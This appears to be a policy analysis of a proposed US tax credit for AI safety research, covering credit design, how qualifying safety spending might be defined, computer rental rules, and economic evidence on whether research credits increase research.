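The choice between a plain credit and a credit on the increase in spending depends on how quickly spending is growing. Let *k* be the credit rate, *g* the growth rate of spending and *r* the discount rate. A credit on the increase costs the government a share *kg*/(1 + *g*) of all safety spending and gives the developer *kr*/(1 + *r*) on an extra dollar. A plain credit that costs the same gives the developer *kg*/(1 + *g*), which is more whenever spending grows faster than the discount rate. The number of people in technical AI safety doubled between 2022 and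 2025, or grew about 26 percent a year. If spending grew at a similar pace, the plain credit would give developers a much larger incentive for the same cost.

The fixed base is the most efficient design in the table because nothing the developer does now can change it, but it works less well over time. If the developer's spending grew to $400 million, the credit would cover $360 million of it. A company that started after the base year would have no spending from that year, so Congress would have to assign it a base.

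### A safety credit within a wider package

In *Racing to Safety* (*SMU Law Review*, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Their central point is that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This matters to politicians who see AI as a race with China and don't want to slow American companies.

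The penalties were more prominent in the 2025 draft. Its abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), lists escalating tax penalties as one of four mechanisms. The published article's abstract lists three mechanisms, and it mentions the recovery of tax benefits but not escalating penalties.

Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes the research incentive as a mix of credits, faster deductions and direct subsidies for safety spending that a company can verify. The draft took the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases too rare to attract much commercial research, as its model. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending and refine them as the field develops, because waiting for perfect measures of safety would preserve capability research's current advantage.

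Neither Narotzki's review nor the article's abstract gives a rate or a base for the credit, so the credit earned on an extra dollar of spending cannot be calculated. The orphan drug credit is one model for the base. It covers a percentage of all qualifying clinical testing costs, currently 25 percent, without subtracting past spending. A safety credit designed the same way would pay the full rate on an extra dollar of qualifying spending.

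A 2025 change in tax law removed most of the reason to offer faster deductions for safety research. According to a summary on Arbel's website, the draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) proposed deduction rules that favoured safety work over pure capability work. Companies then had to spread the cost of all research over five years, so letting them deduct safety research immediately would have been worth about 4 cents per dollar spent, at a 10 percent discount rate. In July 2025 Congress let companies deduct all domestic research immediately. Deduction rules can now favour safety work only if companies can deduct more than its full cost, or if capability research loses its immediate deduction.

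The Congressional Research Service is doubtful about special credits for selected research, and gives the orphan drug credit as an example of such a subsidy. It says there is little evidence to guide the choice of industries or investments. Firms pick the projects with the best private returns, and legislators may not know which projects are best for everyone else. Nobody has measured the social return on AI safety research, so the case for choosing it rests on the argument about spillovers.

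### Safety and capability research compete for the same money

Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the orphan drug credit solved a problem with how they allocated it. A safety credit would likewise aim to change where a laboratory assigns its next team of engineers or cluster of chips. Arbel's example is OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and later, by Arbel's account, left the team with 1 to 2 percent.

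If allocation is the problem, the difference between the subsidies for safety and capability research matters most. At a tax rate of 21 percent, a dollar of research with a credit at rate *k* costs the company 0.79 × (1 − *k*) dollars, allowing for the deduction it loses. The existing credit, worth 8.2 percent on average, can cover both kinds of research, so a dollar of either costs about 73 cents.

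Adding a 25 percent safety credit to the 8.2 percent credit reduces the cost of a dollar of safety research to about 53 cents. The money that would have bought $1 of capability research then buys $1.37 of safety research. If the company can claim only one credit for the same spending, safety research gets the 25 percent credit alone, and the same money buys $1.22 of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its credit to complement the existing incentives, which suggests that companies could claim both, but the group gives no rule for combining them.

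The rule on claiming both credits would determine whether a credit on annual increases had any effect. A company that had to choose would rarely give up a credit of 8.2 cents on an extra dollar of safety research for one of 2.3 cents. If it could claim both, the amount that pays for $1 of capability research would pay for only about $1.03 of safety research.

Raising the general research credit would not shift the mix of research toward safety. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the efficient general rate would be 21 percent if research returns four times as much to society as to the firm. If Congress adopted that rate and companies could claim only one credit, a 25 percent safety credit would be only four percentage points higher than the general one. At the highest ratio the Service cites, twenty to one, the efficient general rate would be 26.6 percent, and the safety credit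 would offer no advantage. Making all research cheaper could also intensify the race between developers, the danger that Jensen and colleagues identify in their model of subsidised computing power.

Besides changing relative costs, a credit gives the company cash that it can spend on anything. If Matrix would have spent its $40 million on safety anyway, a true credit leaves it with $10 million more, some or all of which could go into capability research. This is a reason to prefer a design that pays little for existing safety work but still pays well for each extra dollar spent on safety. The fixed base does both, at least in its early years.

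### Requests for cheaper computing

The gap between the two subsidies can also shrink if the government subsidizes computing more. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to change a rule on which rented computers qualify for the ordinary research credit. The law professor Andrew Leahey explains in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) that a company can claim the cost only if someone else owns and operates the computer, the computer is off the company's premises, and the company is not its "primary user". The Treasury wanted the rule to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. But a developer that reserves part of a cloud provider's data centre may count as the primary user, even though it is buying an ordinary service.

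Leahey supports a change and suggests that the Treasury look at who really bears the risks of owning the equipment. There is a good case for this as tax policy, and safety teams that use reserved computing would benefit too. But most of the money would go to other work. If a safety team uses 2 percent of a laboratory's research computing, it accounts for only 2 percent of the newly eligible spending. At the average credit rate, each $1 billion of that spending would earn the developer roughly $80 million.

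OpenAI made a larger request in the autumn of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that the company suggested the administration work with Congress to extend a 35 percent credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, AI server producers and electrical grid parts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gives the rate as 25 percent, the original level, and notes that the change would probably need legislation. OpenAI argued that the extension would lower the cost of capital, speed up construction and strengthen supply chains. Its filing asked for support for the whole industry and did not request a direct subsidy for OpenAI.

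A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website describes the request as an attempt to repurpose a credit that Congress created to bring chip supply chains back to the United States. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argues that Congress should give such support only in return for clear and measurable public benefits. A safety requirement could be one of them.

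Without a condition of that kind, the larger credit could outweigh a safety credit. A 35 percent credit on a single $10 billion data centre would be worth $3.5 billion. Developers would have to spend $14 billion on qualifying safety research to receive as much from a 25 percent credit.

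## Which spending counts as AI safety research

To create a safety credit, Congress would have to define safety research in terms that a tax auditor can apply. The existing research credit's tests for what counts as research are poorly suited to safety work. Most work that improves a product qualifies under them, but much of the testing and monitoring that protects the public does not.

### Safety work under the existing tests

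Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains how section 41 applies to AI. Research must meet four conditions:

- It takes place in the United States and relates to the company's business.
- It seeks technological information that will help the company develop a new or better product, process, software or technique.
- At least 80 percent of the research activity is part of a process of experimentation, in which the company faces a technical uncertainty and compares ways to resolve it.
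- It is not an excluded activity, such as routine data collection, market research or research after commercial production begins.

Interpretability research usually qualifies because a team that wants to detect deception inside a model doesn't know which method will work, so it tries several and compares the results. Developing a new evaluation qualifies for the same reason.

Running an existing evaluation on each new model is harder to classify. The method is no longer uncertain, and section 41 excludes routine testing for quality control. But Compute Law Blog says that iterative testing of a model's performance typically qualifies when the outcome is uncertain. A developer that tests an unfinished model and retrains it based on the results can therefore argue that the test is part of an experiment. The argument is weaker if the developer runs the same test on a finished model to decide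 whether to release it, although that test may do more to protect the public.

Most spending on monitoring doesn't qualify because the monitoring happens after release. A developer may be able to claim for designing a new way to detect misuse, but not for paying people to review the alerts. Spending on policy staff doesn't qualify either, because deciding when the company should pause a model is a management task, and studying how people react to AI is social science, which is usually excluded.

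Under the 80 percent rule, a $10 million project passes if $8 million goes on experiments but fails if only $7.9 million does. If it fails, the company may still be able to claim for a smaller part of the project that passes on its own.

The 65 percent rule for contractors discourages independent testing. A developer can count all of the $1 million it spends on its own testers' wages, but only $650,000 of the $1 million it pays an outside evaluator for the same research. Outsiders have less reason to overlook a bad result, so a safety credit should arguably count their fees in full.

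A deeper problem is that requiring research to improve a product or process favors work that the developer has the most commercial reason to do anyway. A project to reduce errors in a paid chatbot plainly meets the requirement. But suppose a team deliberately trains a small model to deceive people, so that it can study how deception develops. The developer will never sell that model, so it has to argue that the study will improve its testing methods or its other models.

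### The eight areas in the 25 percent proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation uses only one line to define each of the eight areas in its proposed credit. The table lists shortened definitions from Haykel's explanation, with invented examples of ordinary work that could fit them.

| Area | Definition | Ordinary work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Ensuring that AI systems align with human values | Training a chatbot to be polite and helpful |
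| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Making a model cope with spelling mistakes |
| AI security | Protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised access | Managing staff passwords |
| Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | Showing customers why the software rejected an invoice |
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | Corporate compliance |
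| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Meeting existing privacy laws |
| Fairness | Ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits | Adding languages to a voice assistant |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Redesigning a coding assistant |

Haykel calls this approach "expansive". The explanation defines fairness more broadly than the group's original memo, which refers to finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes. The narrower definition fits the spillover argument well, because if a bank uses a biased model to assess loans, the people it wrongly turns down are not the developer's customers. But a voice assistant that understands more languages attracts more customers, and the developer can charge them for it.

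Research on human-AI collaboration is even closer to ordinary product development. A study of why doctors accept wrong advice from an AI system could prevent serious harm, and so could a better way for people to supervise AI agents. But almost any change to a chatbot's interface is also meant to help people work with AI more effectively. Adding the section 41 tests would not separate safety research from product development, because the study of doctors might fail them as social science while the engineering work on the interface passed.

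A broad definition makes the credit more expensive and less effective. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on alignment and dangerous-capability tests, and $200 million on product work that also fits the eight areas. A 25 percent credit on all of it would cost $60 million a year, of which $50 million would go to the product work. Like the existing research credit, this one would give the developer no reason to move an engineer from the interface team to the alignment team.

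### Work that improves both safety and the product

Even a narrow definition must specify how to treat research that serves both purposes. The most expensive example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

Spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on usefulness because the same training run can serve both. One rater may prefer the clearer of two recipes, while another may prefer a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer combines these judgements and pays one computing bill. It could count the ratings about dangerous requests, but their share of the ratings may not match their share of the cost.

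One way to divide a joint cost is to count only what safety adds to it. If training costs $40 million with the safety ratings and would have cost $34 million without them, $6 million qualifies. This is close to what a corrective subsidy should pay for, since the developer would have bought the rest for its own benefit. But the $34 million is the estimated cost of a training run that never happened, and only the developer is in a position to estimate it.

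Interpretability and robustness research can also improve both safety and commercial performance. A method that finds the internal cause of a false answer can help expose deception and help engineers make the product more accurate. A robust model may resist attempts to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, and may also handle a customer's badly scanned documents.

In these cases it can help to ask who suffers if the work isn't done. When a medical chatbot gets a dose wrong, the victim is often the person using it, and the supplier may lose business, whereas a weapon made with a model's help harms strangers. Congress could limit the credit to work that mainly protects people outside the transaction. This would exclude much valuable work on reliability, but customers already give developers a reason to do that work.

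### Computing and the primary-user rule

Cloud computing is the largest qualifying expense for many AI startups, according to Compute Law Blog. Whether a company can claim it depends on the primary-user rule, which dates from 1989.

The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, an article by advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, traces the rule's history. The original 1981 credit could cover payments to use any equipment in research. Congress limited this to computers in 1986, when they were large and often too expensive for small companies to buy. In 1989, the Treasury added its conditions on ownership, location and "primary" use. At the time, companies often used terminals to share a central computer.

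The section 41 rules define neither "computer" nor "primary". Suppose a data centre has four equal halls, and a developer rents every chip in one of them. If each hall counts as a computer, the developer is the only user and cannot claim the rent. It probably can if the whole data centre counts as one computer, because it then uses only a quarter of it. The Tax Adviser suggests that "primary" might reasonably mean more than 50 percent of use, but customers who buy computing on demand may not know who else is using the machines.

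The rule also disadvantages secure research. A developer may want to reserve machines for its own use to protect its model weights, but doing so makes the developer more likely to count as the machines' primary user.

In the Bloomberg Tax column supporting OpenAI's June 2026 request to change the rule, Leahey suggests a safe harbour, meaning a set of conditions under which a company can presume that it qualifies. The company would be buying a service, and could claim the credit, if the provider:

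- owns the equipment;
- operates and maintains it;
- keeps it off the customer's premises;
- bears the risks and costs of ownership.

The IRS could still reject the claim if the customer was really the owner. Leahey gives the examples of a customer that bears the risk of the hardware losing value and one that passes its own equipment through a provider that does little else. The customer's case would be stronger if unrelated companies could rent similar machines.

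This would settle the case of the rented hall, but perhaps not the largest contracts. A developer that promises to pay for new chips for their whole useful life, whether or not it needs them, takes on much of the risk that they will become obsolete. The IRS could then treat the developer as the owner even if the cloud provider holds title.

The Treasury could change the rule without new legislation, because Congress gave it explicit authority over computer rental costs. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have answered OpenAI publicly. Its list of regulatory priorities for the year beginning in October 2026 has 121 projects and includes deregulation as a theme, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026). The Treasury can change the list during the year.

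Developers that own their computers face a different obstacle, because the Section 41 research credit covers supplies but excludes property that loses value over several years, which normally rules out servers. Meta has reportedly claimed the credit for its AI data centres by treating them as experimental "pilot models". Gioino (2026), in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*, reports that seven senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the claim in October. They wrote that research credits cut Meta's federal tax by $6.6 billion from 2023 to 2025. That figure covers all of Meta's research, and the senators asked how much of it came from chips and other data-centre equipment. Meta says that the facilities require real experimentation.

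A safety credit could avoid both problems by paying for computing time. If a safety team used 10 million chip-hours and the law set a standard price of $2 an hour, the developer could count $20 million, whether it owned the chips or rented them. Counting computing time would matter more as AI agents took over research tasks, because spending would shift from wages, which clearly qualify, to computing, which may not. The developer would need reliable records of which computing jobs were for safety.

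### Four ways to write the definition

The simplest method is a closed list of qualifying activities. Developers know in advance what counts, and the IRS doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. But a list goes out of date. One written in 2020 would probably have omitted tests for whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being evaluated. Congress could write broader categories, but the eight areas show that these may also cover work it didn't intend to subsidize.

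A purpose test would accept any work whose main aim is to prevent harm, including methods nobody has thought of yet. But developers could not be sure which projects would qualify. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that the IRS will accept a project, a 25 percent credit is worth only 12.5 percent to the developer when deciding whether to go ahead. The developer also writes most of the documents that show a project's purpose, which makes it easier to relabel other work as safety research.

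Another approach is to classify a project by how the company uses its results. Under a predominant-use rule, a project would count in full if more than half of its use was for safety, and otherwise not at all. Computing logs can help measure use, but the use of a scientific finding may not be clear until years after the company files its tax return.

The research tax credit already has a rule for software with two uses. Companies face stricter tests when they claim the credit for software that supports their own administration. If such software also serves outsiders, a company can first separate the parts that only outsiders use. It can then count 25 percent of the remaining cost if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of the use. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a $400,000 analytics system that staff use for financial planning and customers can also view.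 If customers account for 10 percent of the use, $100,000 counts. A similar rule for safety would be crude, but it would spare the IRS from deciding whether a training run was 45 or 55 percent about safety.

Finally, a technical body could approve projects before developers spend the money. An obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The orphan drug credit works similarly, with the Food and Drug Administration deciding which drugs have orphan status and the IRS handling the tax claims. Under the proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, NIST would at most give advice.

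Advance approval would let developers know whether their spending qualifies before they commit to it, and would leave the technical judgement to people who understand the research. But it would take time, and a developer that finds a worrying result three weeks before a launch can't wait three months for permission to investigate. The agency could instead approve a year's research programme and allow changes within it. It would still need enough expert staff, and developers would have to show it their plans.

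### A $100 million budget under each method

Suppose a developer calls $100 million of its annual spending "safety". The money goes to five activities:

- **Training from human feedback, $40 million.** Its main purpose is to improve the product, and 40 percent of its use is for safety.
- **Interpretability, $15 million.** Eighty percent of its use is for safety, and the rest helps engineers fix ordinary errors.
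- **Evaluations for dangerous capabilities, $20 million.** The developer spends $5 million on inventing new tests and $15 million on running existing ones before release.
- **Monitoring for misuse, $15 million.** Eighty percent of the work concerns dangerous use, and the rest concerns unpaid bills and spam. It is all routine.
- **Policy staff, $10 million.** The company hired them to manage its risk policy, but they spend 70 percent of their time on lobbying and customers' questions.

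The table shows how much would qualify, in millions of dollars, assuming for now that all computing costs count. The closed-list figures use a generous reading of the eight areas. The pre-approval figures assume that CAISI rejects routine monitoring and policy work and accepts only the $6 million that safety adds to the cost of training.

| Activity | Section 41 tests | Closed list | Purpose test | Predominant use | Pre-approval |
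|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human feedback | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Policy staff | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **100** | **60** | **50** | **41** |
| **25% credit on the total** | **15** | **25** | **15** | **12.5** | **10.25** |

The section 41 tests and the purpose test each count $60 million, but only $20 million qualifies under both. The other $40 million that qualifies under section 41 is training that the developer needs for its product anyway. The purpose test excludes that training and counts the routine evaluations and monitoring instead.

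The wording of a definition can matter more than the method it uses. A closed list that named only interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations would cover $35 million instead of $100 million. Under the purpose test, the total would rise from $60 million to $100 million if the developer persuaded the IRS that its feedback training was mainly aimed at alignment.

The predominant-use rule gives the developer a strong reason to raise the safety share of that training above half. Going from 40 to 51 percent would require redirecting about $4.4 million of work and would increase the credit by $10 million. Counting each activity in proportion to its safety use would remove this jump and give a total of $63 million. Counting a quarter of every mixed activity, as the software rule does, would give $40 million.

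Now suppose half of the budget is rented computing: $25 million for feedback training, $8 million for interpretability, $12 million for evaluations and $5 million for monitoring. If the safety credit copied the primary-user rule and the developer reserved all the machines for itself, none of the rent would count. Qualifying spending would fall from $100 million to $50 million under the closed list, and from $50 million to $25 million under the predominant-use rule.

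## Whether research credits produce additional research

Even if safety research were perfectly defined, it would be unclear how much more of it a credit would produce. Economists have tried for decades to measure the effect of ordinary research credits, and their estimates differ widely.

### What an added dollar costs

The usual measure is the user-cost elasticity, the percentage rise in research spending when its after-tax cost falls by one percent. Suppose a company would spend *R*₀ on research without a credit. A credit at rate *k* on all of its research lowers the cost of each dollar to 1 − *k*. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, the company will spend

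*R* = *R*₀ / (1 − *k*)^*ε*.

With an elasticity of 0.5, a company that would spend $100 million on research without a credit would spend $115.5 million with a 25 percent credit (100 divided by the square root of 0.75). The credit applies to all of that spending, so it costs the Treasury $28.9 million. Only $15.5 million of the research is new, so the Treasury pays about $1.87 for each added dollar of research.

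The table repeats the calculation for higher elasticities. It leaves out any deduction that the company loses by claiming the credit.

| Elasticity | Research with the credit | Cost of the credit | Added research | Public cost per added dollar | Additionality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | $115.5 million | $28.9 million | $15.5 million | $1.87 | 13% |
| 1 | $133.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $1.00 | 25% |
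| 2 | $177.8 million | $44.4 million | $77.8 million | $0.57 | 44% |
| 4 | $316.0 million | $79.0 million | $216.0 million | $0.37 | 68% |

At an elasticity of 1, the company still spends $100 million of its own money, and the government pays for the whole increase. At 0.5, the company's own spending falls to $86.6 million, because part of the credit replaces money it would have spent anyway. At 2, its own spending rises to $133.3 million.

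These figures are for a credit on all spending. If the credit applied only to spending above a fixed base of $100 million, the public would pay 25 cents per added dollar of research at any elasticity. The elasticity would affect only how much research the credit produced.

According to the Congressional Research Service, older studies put the elasticity of research spending with respect to its cost at around 1, while recent ones put it between 2 and 4. The Service calculates that the existing US credit raises research spending by 8.6 percent if the elasticity is 1 and by 34.3 percent if it is 4. If the credit were a flat 8.2 percent of research spending, each added dollar of research would cost the government about $1.04 at an elasticity of 1 and 32 cents at an elasticity of 4.

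### The British reform of 2008

Some of the highest estimates come from the United Kingdom. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) examines a reform that let more companies into a generous scheme for small and medium-sized firms. An earlier version of the paper (2020) gives the details.

In August 2008 the government raised the scheme's ceiling on a company's assets from €43 million to €86 million, and doubled the ceilings on sales and staff. Companies in the scheme could deduct £175 from their taxable profit for every £100 they spent on research, compared with £130 for larger companies. Small companies without profits could also take part of the benefit in cash. The scheme made research about a fifth cheaper for the newly eligible companies.

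A company with assets of €85 million is much like one with €87 million, except that the first could meet the new asset limit. If research jumps at the limit, the tax break is probably the reason. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to 5,888 companies with assets between €61 million and €111 million.

The comparison is convincing for several reasons. No other government programme used the new limits, so companies just below the €86 million asset limit did not gain some other advantage at the same time. The study sorted companies by their assets in 2007, before they had much reason to adjust them, and found no cluster just under the limit. Research and patents also showed no significant jump at the limit before the reform.

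From 2009 to 2011, companies just below the asset line spent about £60,400 a year more on research than those just above it, after adjusting for earlier differences. This is large relative to the average of £74,000 in the years before, which was low because most of the companies did no research. Being below the line raised a company's chance of qualifying by only about 35 percentage points, because qualifying also depended on the other limits and later growth. Dividing £60,400 by 0.353 gives an increase of about £171,000 a year for a company that changed schemes.

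Dechezleprêtre and colleagues measured the changes in research spending and its after-tax cost against their midpoints. Spending rose from £74,000 to about £245,000, a difference of 107 percent of the midpoint, while the after-tax cost differed by 27 percent. The elasticity is the ratio of these two percentages, about 4.

Patent filings rose by about 60 percent, and the effect lasted until at least 2015, seven years after the reform. Patents are a useful check because relabeling an ordinary expense as research won't produce an invention. The extra patents do not seem to have been trivial. Companies filed more of them at the European and American patent offices, which cost more than the British one, and more of them were among the most cited in their field.

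The extra research also helped other companies. In technologies with no more than about 200 patenting firms, one company's research raised a closely related company's patents by about 40 percent as much as it raised the first company's own. The study found no clear spillover in larger fields, where the effect of one company's work is harder to detect. AI safety is a small field, so a single laboratory's findings could noticeably affect the others if it publishes them.

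### Which companies responded

The elasticity of 4 comes from medium-sized British companies, many of them short of money. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues divided industries by how much cash their firms held relative to their capital, and found statistically significant effects on both research and patents only in the industries with less cash. Among companies less short of money, the elasticity was about 1.3. At that elasticity, a 25 percent credit costs 80 cents per added dollar of research instead of 37 cents.

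A company that cannot borrow may have good projects it cannot fund, and a tax break gives it the money to start them. The reform also coincided with a financial crisis in which banks were reluctant to lend, although the effect on patents outlasted the crisis. The estimate is imprecise because only 329 companies in the sample did any research between 2009 and 2011. The study could rule out an elasticity below 1.1 but could not determine with much precision how far above that the true figure was.

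Other British studies disagree about how much research each pound of tax relief produces. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that £1 of relief produced between £2.90 and £3.90 of research in smaller companies. Scott and Glinert's *Evaluation of the Research and Development Expenditure Credit (RDEC)* (2020), a report for the British tax authority, reviews a study by Guceri and Liu that used the same reform and found only £1 to £1.50. The authority's own 2019 evaluation of the small-company scheme found between £0.60 and £1.28.

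For large companies, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues give a figure of £1.50 of added research per £1, but they assumed an elasticity of 1.1. Scott and Glinert instead estimated the response of companies that claimed the large-company credit and its predecessor. They estimated an elasticity between 2.5 and 2.9, and £2.40 to £2.70 of added research per £1.

This result warrants caution. The after-tax cost of research varied little between the companies, and some of the variation came from whether a company was making a profit, which can affect its research budget directly. Scott and Glinert also kept only companies that had claimed for at least six years in a row. The 2008 reform provides a cleaner comparison, but of smaller companies.

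In *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) analysed tax and survey records from 19 OECD countries to explain why studies of individual firms find larger effects than studies of whole economies. One reason is that many eligible companies never claim. The other is that tax incentives are less effective, sometimes much less, for large companies and for those that do a lot of research. Studies that give every firm equal weight mostly reflect the response of small firms, and so overstate the effect on the national total, which depends on large ones.

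Large companies also receive most of the money. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2013, corporations with receipts of $250 million or more made 14 percent of the claims for the US research credit and received 85 percent of its value. If the elasticity were 0.5 for large companies and 4 for smaller ones, the $85 million that large companies received from every $100 million spent on a 25 percent credit would produce about $45 million of new research. The $15 million for smaller companies would produce about $41 million.

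A credit can be worthwhile even if its public cost per added dollar of research is high, because most of that cost is a transfer from taxpayers to companies. Society loses only the value of the resources used in the research, plus the economic damage from raising the tax. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite an estimate that this damage is 40 percent of the money raised. On that estimate, an added dollar of research would have to be worth about $1.75 to society to justify the credit at an elasticity of 0.5, and $1.23 at an elasticity of 2. Safety research with large spillovers could meet either threshold, but research that mostly benefits the company could not.

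### American evidence and the switch of 2022

US studies of the research credit have mostly found that it increases research. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (Rao 2016) used confidential tax returns from 1981 to 1991, the credit's first decade, and found that the average company did more research when the after-tax cost of research fell. Chang (2012) compared American states, using changes in federal tax law that altered the value of state incentives. The study estimated an average elasticity of 2, within a range of 1.6 to 2.9.

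However, research may increase in one state because companies move it from another. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, cite earlier work concluding that research credits mainly affect where companies do their research. They read Rao's results as evidence that credits mainly change the type of research companies do. That would be disappointing for a general credit but encouraging for a safety credit, which is meant to change the type of research, as long as companies change the work itself and don't just relabel it.

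Cowx and colleagues studied the 2022 change that made companies spread the research deduction over five years. They compared companies whose fiscal year ended that December, which faced the new rule, with companies whose fiscal year ended between September and November, which did not yet. In the first group, taxes paid rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 20 percent of pre-tax profit.

Research in these companies fell by 4.5 percent on average relative to the comparison group. In the most research-intensive companies, it fell by 11.6 percent, or about $18 billion in total. When Cowx and colleagues looked only at companies that disclosed the rule's effect in their accounts, the average decline was the same size but no longer statistically significant.

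Their figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. In their example, a company spends $304 million on research. The value of its deduction falls from $63.8 million under the old rule to $53 million under the new one, so the after-tax cost rises from about $240 million to $251 million, or 4.5 percent. A 4.5 percent fall in research implies an elasticity of about 1.

The true figure may be higher, because the law that imposed the new rule also let companies keep their full deduction when they claimed the research credit. The Congressional Research Service accounts for this and estimates that the user cost rose by only about 2.5 percent, which would imply an elasticity of about 1.8. Neither figure measures only how companies respond to price, because the new rule also left them with less cash, as the first-year tax saving fell from $63.8 million to $6.4 million.

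Access to cash seems to have mattered a great deal. Research fell by 14 percent in companies whose operations were losing cash, and by 26 percent in those that looked short of finance on an index of size and age. Companies with easier access to money largely kept up their research, but bought back fewer shares and, on some measures, cut their capital spending.

A wealthy company may treat research as one of the last things to cut when its tax bill rises. Likewise, when its tax bill falls, it may pay the savings to shareholders or buy equipment instead of doing more research. For a frontier developer, equipment includes the chips it uses to train more capable models.

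This evidence covers a single year, and many executives had expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect. Companies may need longer to change the size of their research teams. The immediate deduction was restored in 2025, which offers another test. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) describes special rules for costs from 2022 to 2024 that companies had not yet deducted. Faster deductions for these old costs provide cash without making new research cheaper, so future studies may be able to separate the effect of extra cash from the effect of cheaper research.

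### How far this applies to frontier developers

None of these studies gives a separate estimate for frontier developers. In size and access to capital, the leading developers resemble the companies that responded less to the credits. Arbel describes OpenAI as flush with capital. If a laboratory that can raise billions of dollars from investors forgoes a $10 million interpretability project, a lack of cash is not the reason.

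The evidence on research-intensive companies seems to conflict. Appelt and colleagues find that these companies respond less than others, while Cowx and colleagues find that they cut research the most. The findings may differ because the studies count different companies as research-intensive. Cowx and colleagues ranked companies by research relative to assets, and those at the top had average assets of $1.7 billion, compared with $7.5 billion for all the companies that faced the rule. Many of the top-ranked companies were probably small firms that depended on outside finance. A frontier developer also does a great deal of research but is otherwise very different from these firms.

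Well-established companies can use a tax break promptly. Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, found that the average firm was entitled to 41 cents of tax benefits per dollar of research between 2012 and 2016 and realised 36 cents after accounting for delays. Young, small firms that were losing money realised 23 cents. So the firms most likely to respond to a credit often get the least from it.

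Unlike a general research credit, a safety credit can succeed without increasing a company's total research budget, by shifting work from capability to safety. Moving people between teams is easier than expanding the organisation, so the elasticity could be higher for safety research than for research in general.

That is a reason for hope, but it does not show how much research a credit would add. A developer that sets its safety budget to satisfy a public commitment or meet a launch date may respond little to a 25 percent discount. If a developer that spends $40 million on safety had an elasticity of 0.5, a 25 percent credit on all of its safety spending would add $6.2 million of research and cost $11.5 million. With an elasticity of 1.3, the credit would add $18.1 million and cost $14.5 million. Congress would have to choose a rate without knowing which elasticity is closer to the truth.

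### Higher pay instead of more research

All these estimates measure spending, which can rise without any increase in the amount of research. Much of the cost of research is pay. If few people have the necessary skills, companies that use the subsidy to compete for them will bid up their salaries.

In *Does government R&D policy mainly benefit scientists and engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, particularly in fields close to defence such as aeronautical engineering and physics. Estimates that ignored this could overstate the effect of the spending on research by 30 to 50 percent. Goolsbee studied direct government funding, but a tax credit can also raise the demand for researchers.

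Suppose developers employ 80 safety researchers at $500,000 each, for a payroll of $40 million. If the developers' elasticity is 1, a 25 percent credit raises the payroll by a third, to $53.3 million. If the number of qualified people rises by half a percent for every one percent rise in pay, the developers end up with about 88 researchers at about $606,000 each. The 33 percent increase in spending therefore produces only a 10 percent increase in the number of researchers.

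The credit costs $13.3 million in this example, or about $1.7 million for each added researcher. That is $3.31 for every dollar of new research valued at the old salaries, compared with $1.00 in the calculation based only on spending.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues consider this problem and think it was probably minor in the British case, because researchers can move to the United Kingdom from abroad and companies would not have filed so many more patents if the money had gone only into pay. The increase in patents is good evidence that the companies in the study did more research, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a subsidy reaches a whole profession. Companies on both sides of the €86 million line hired from the same labour market, so a general rise in pay would have affected both groups and not shown up in the comparison. The newly eligible companies also accounted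 for too little research to raise pay nationally.

About 600 technical researchers work on AI safety worldwide, and a few laboratories compete for the most experienced. A safety credit would go to the field's main employers, so in the short run it might raise researchers' salaries more than it increases their number.

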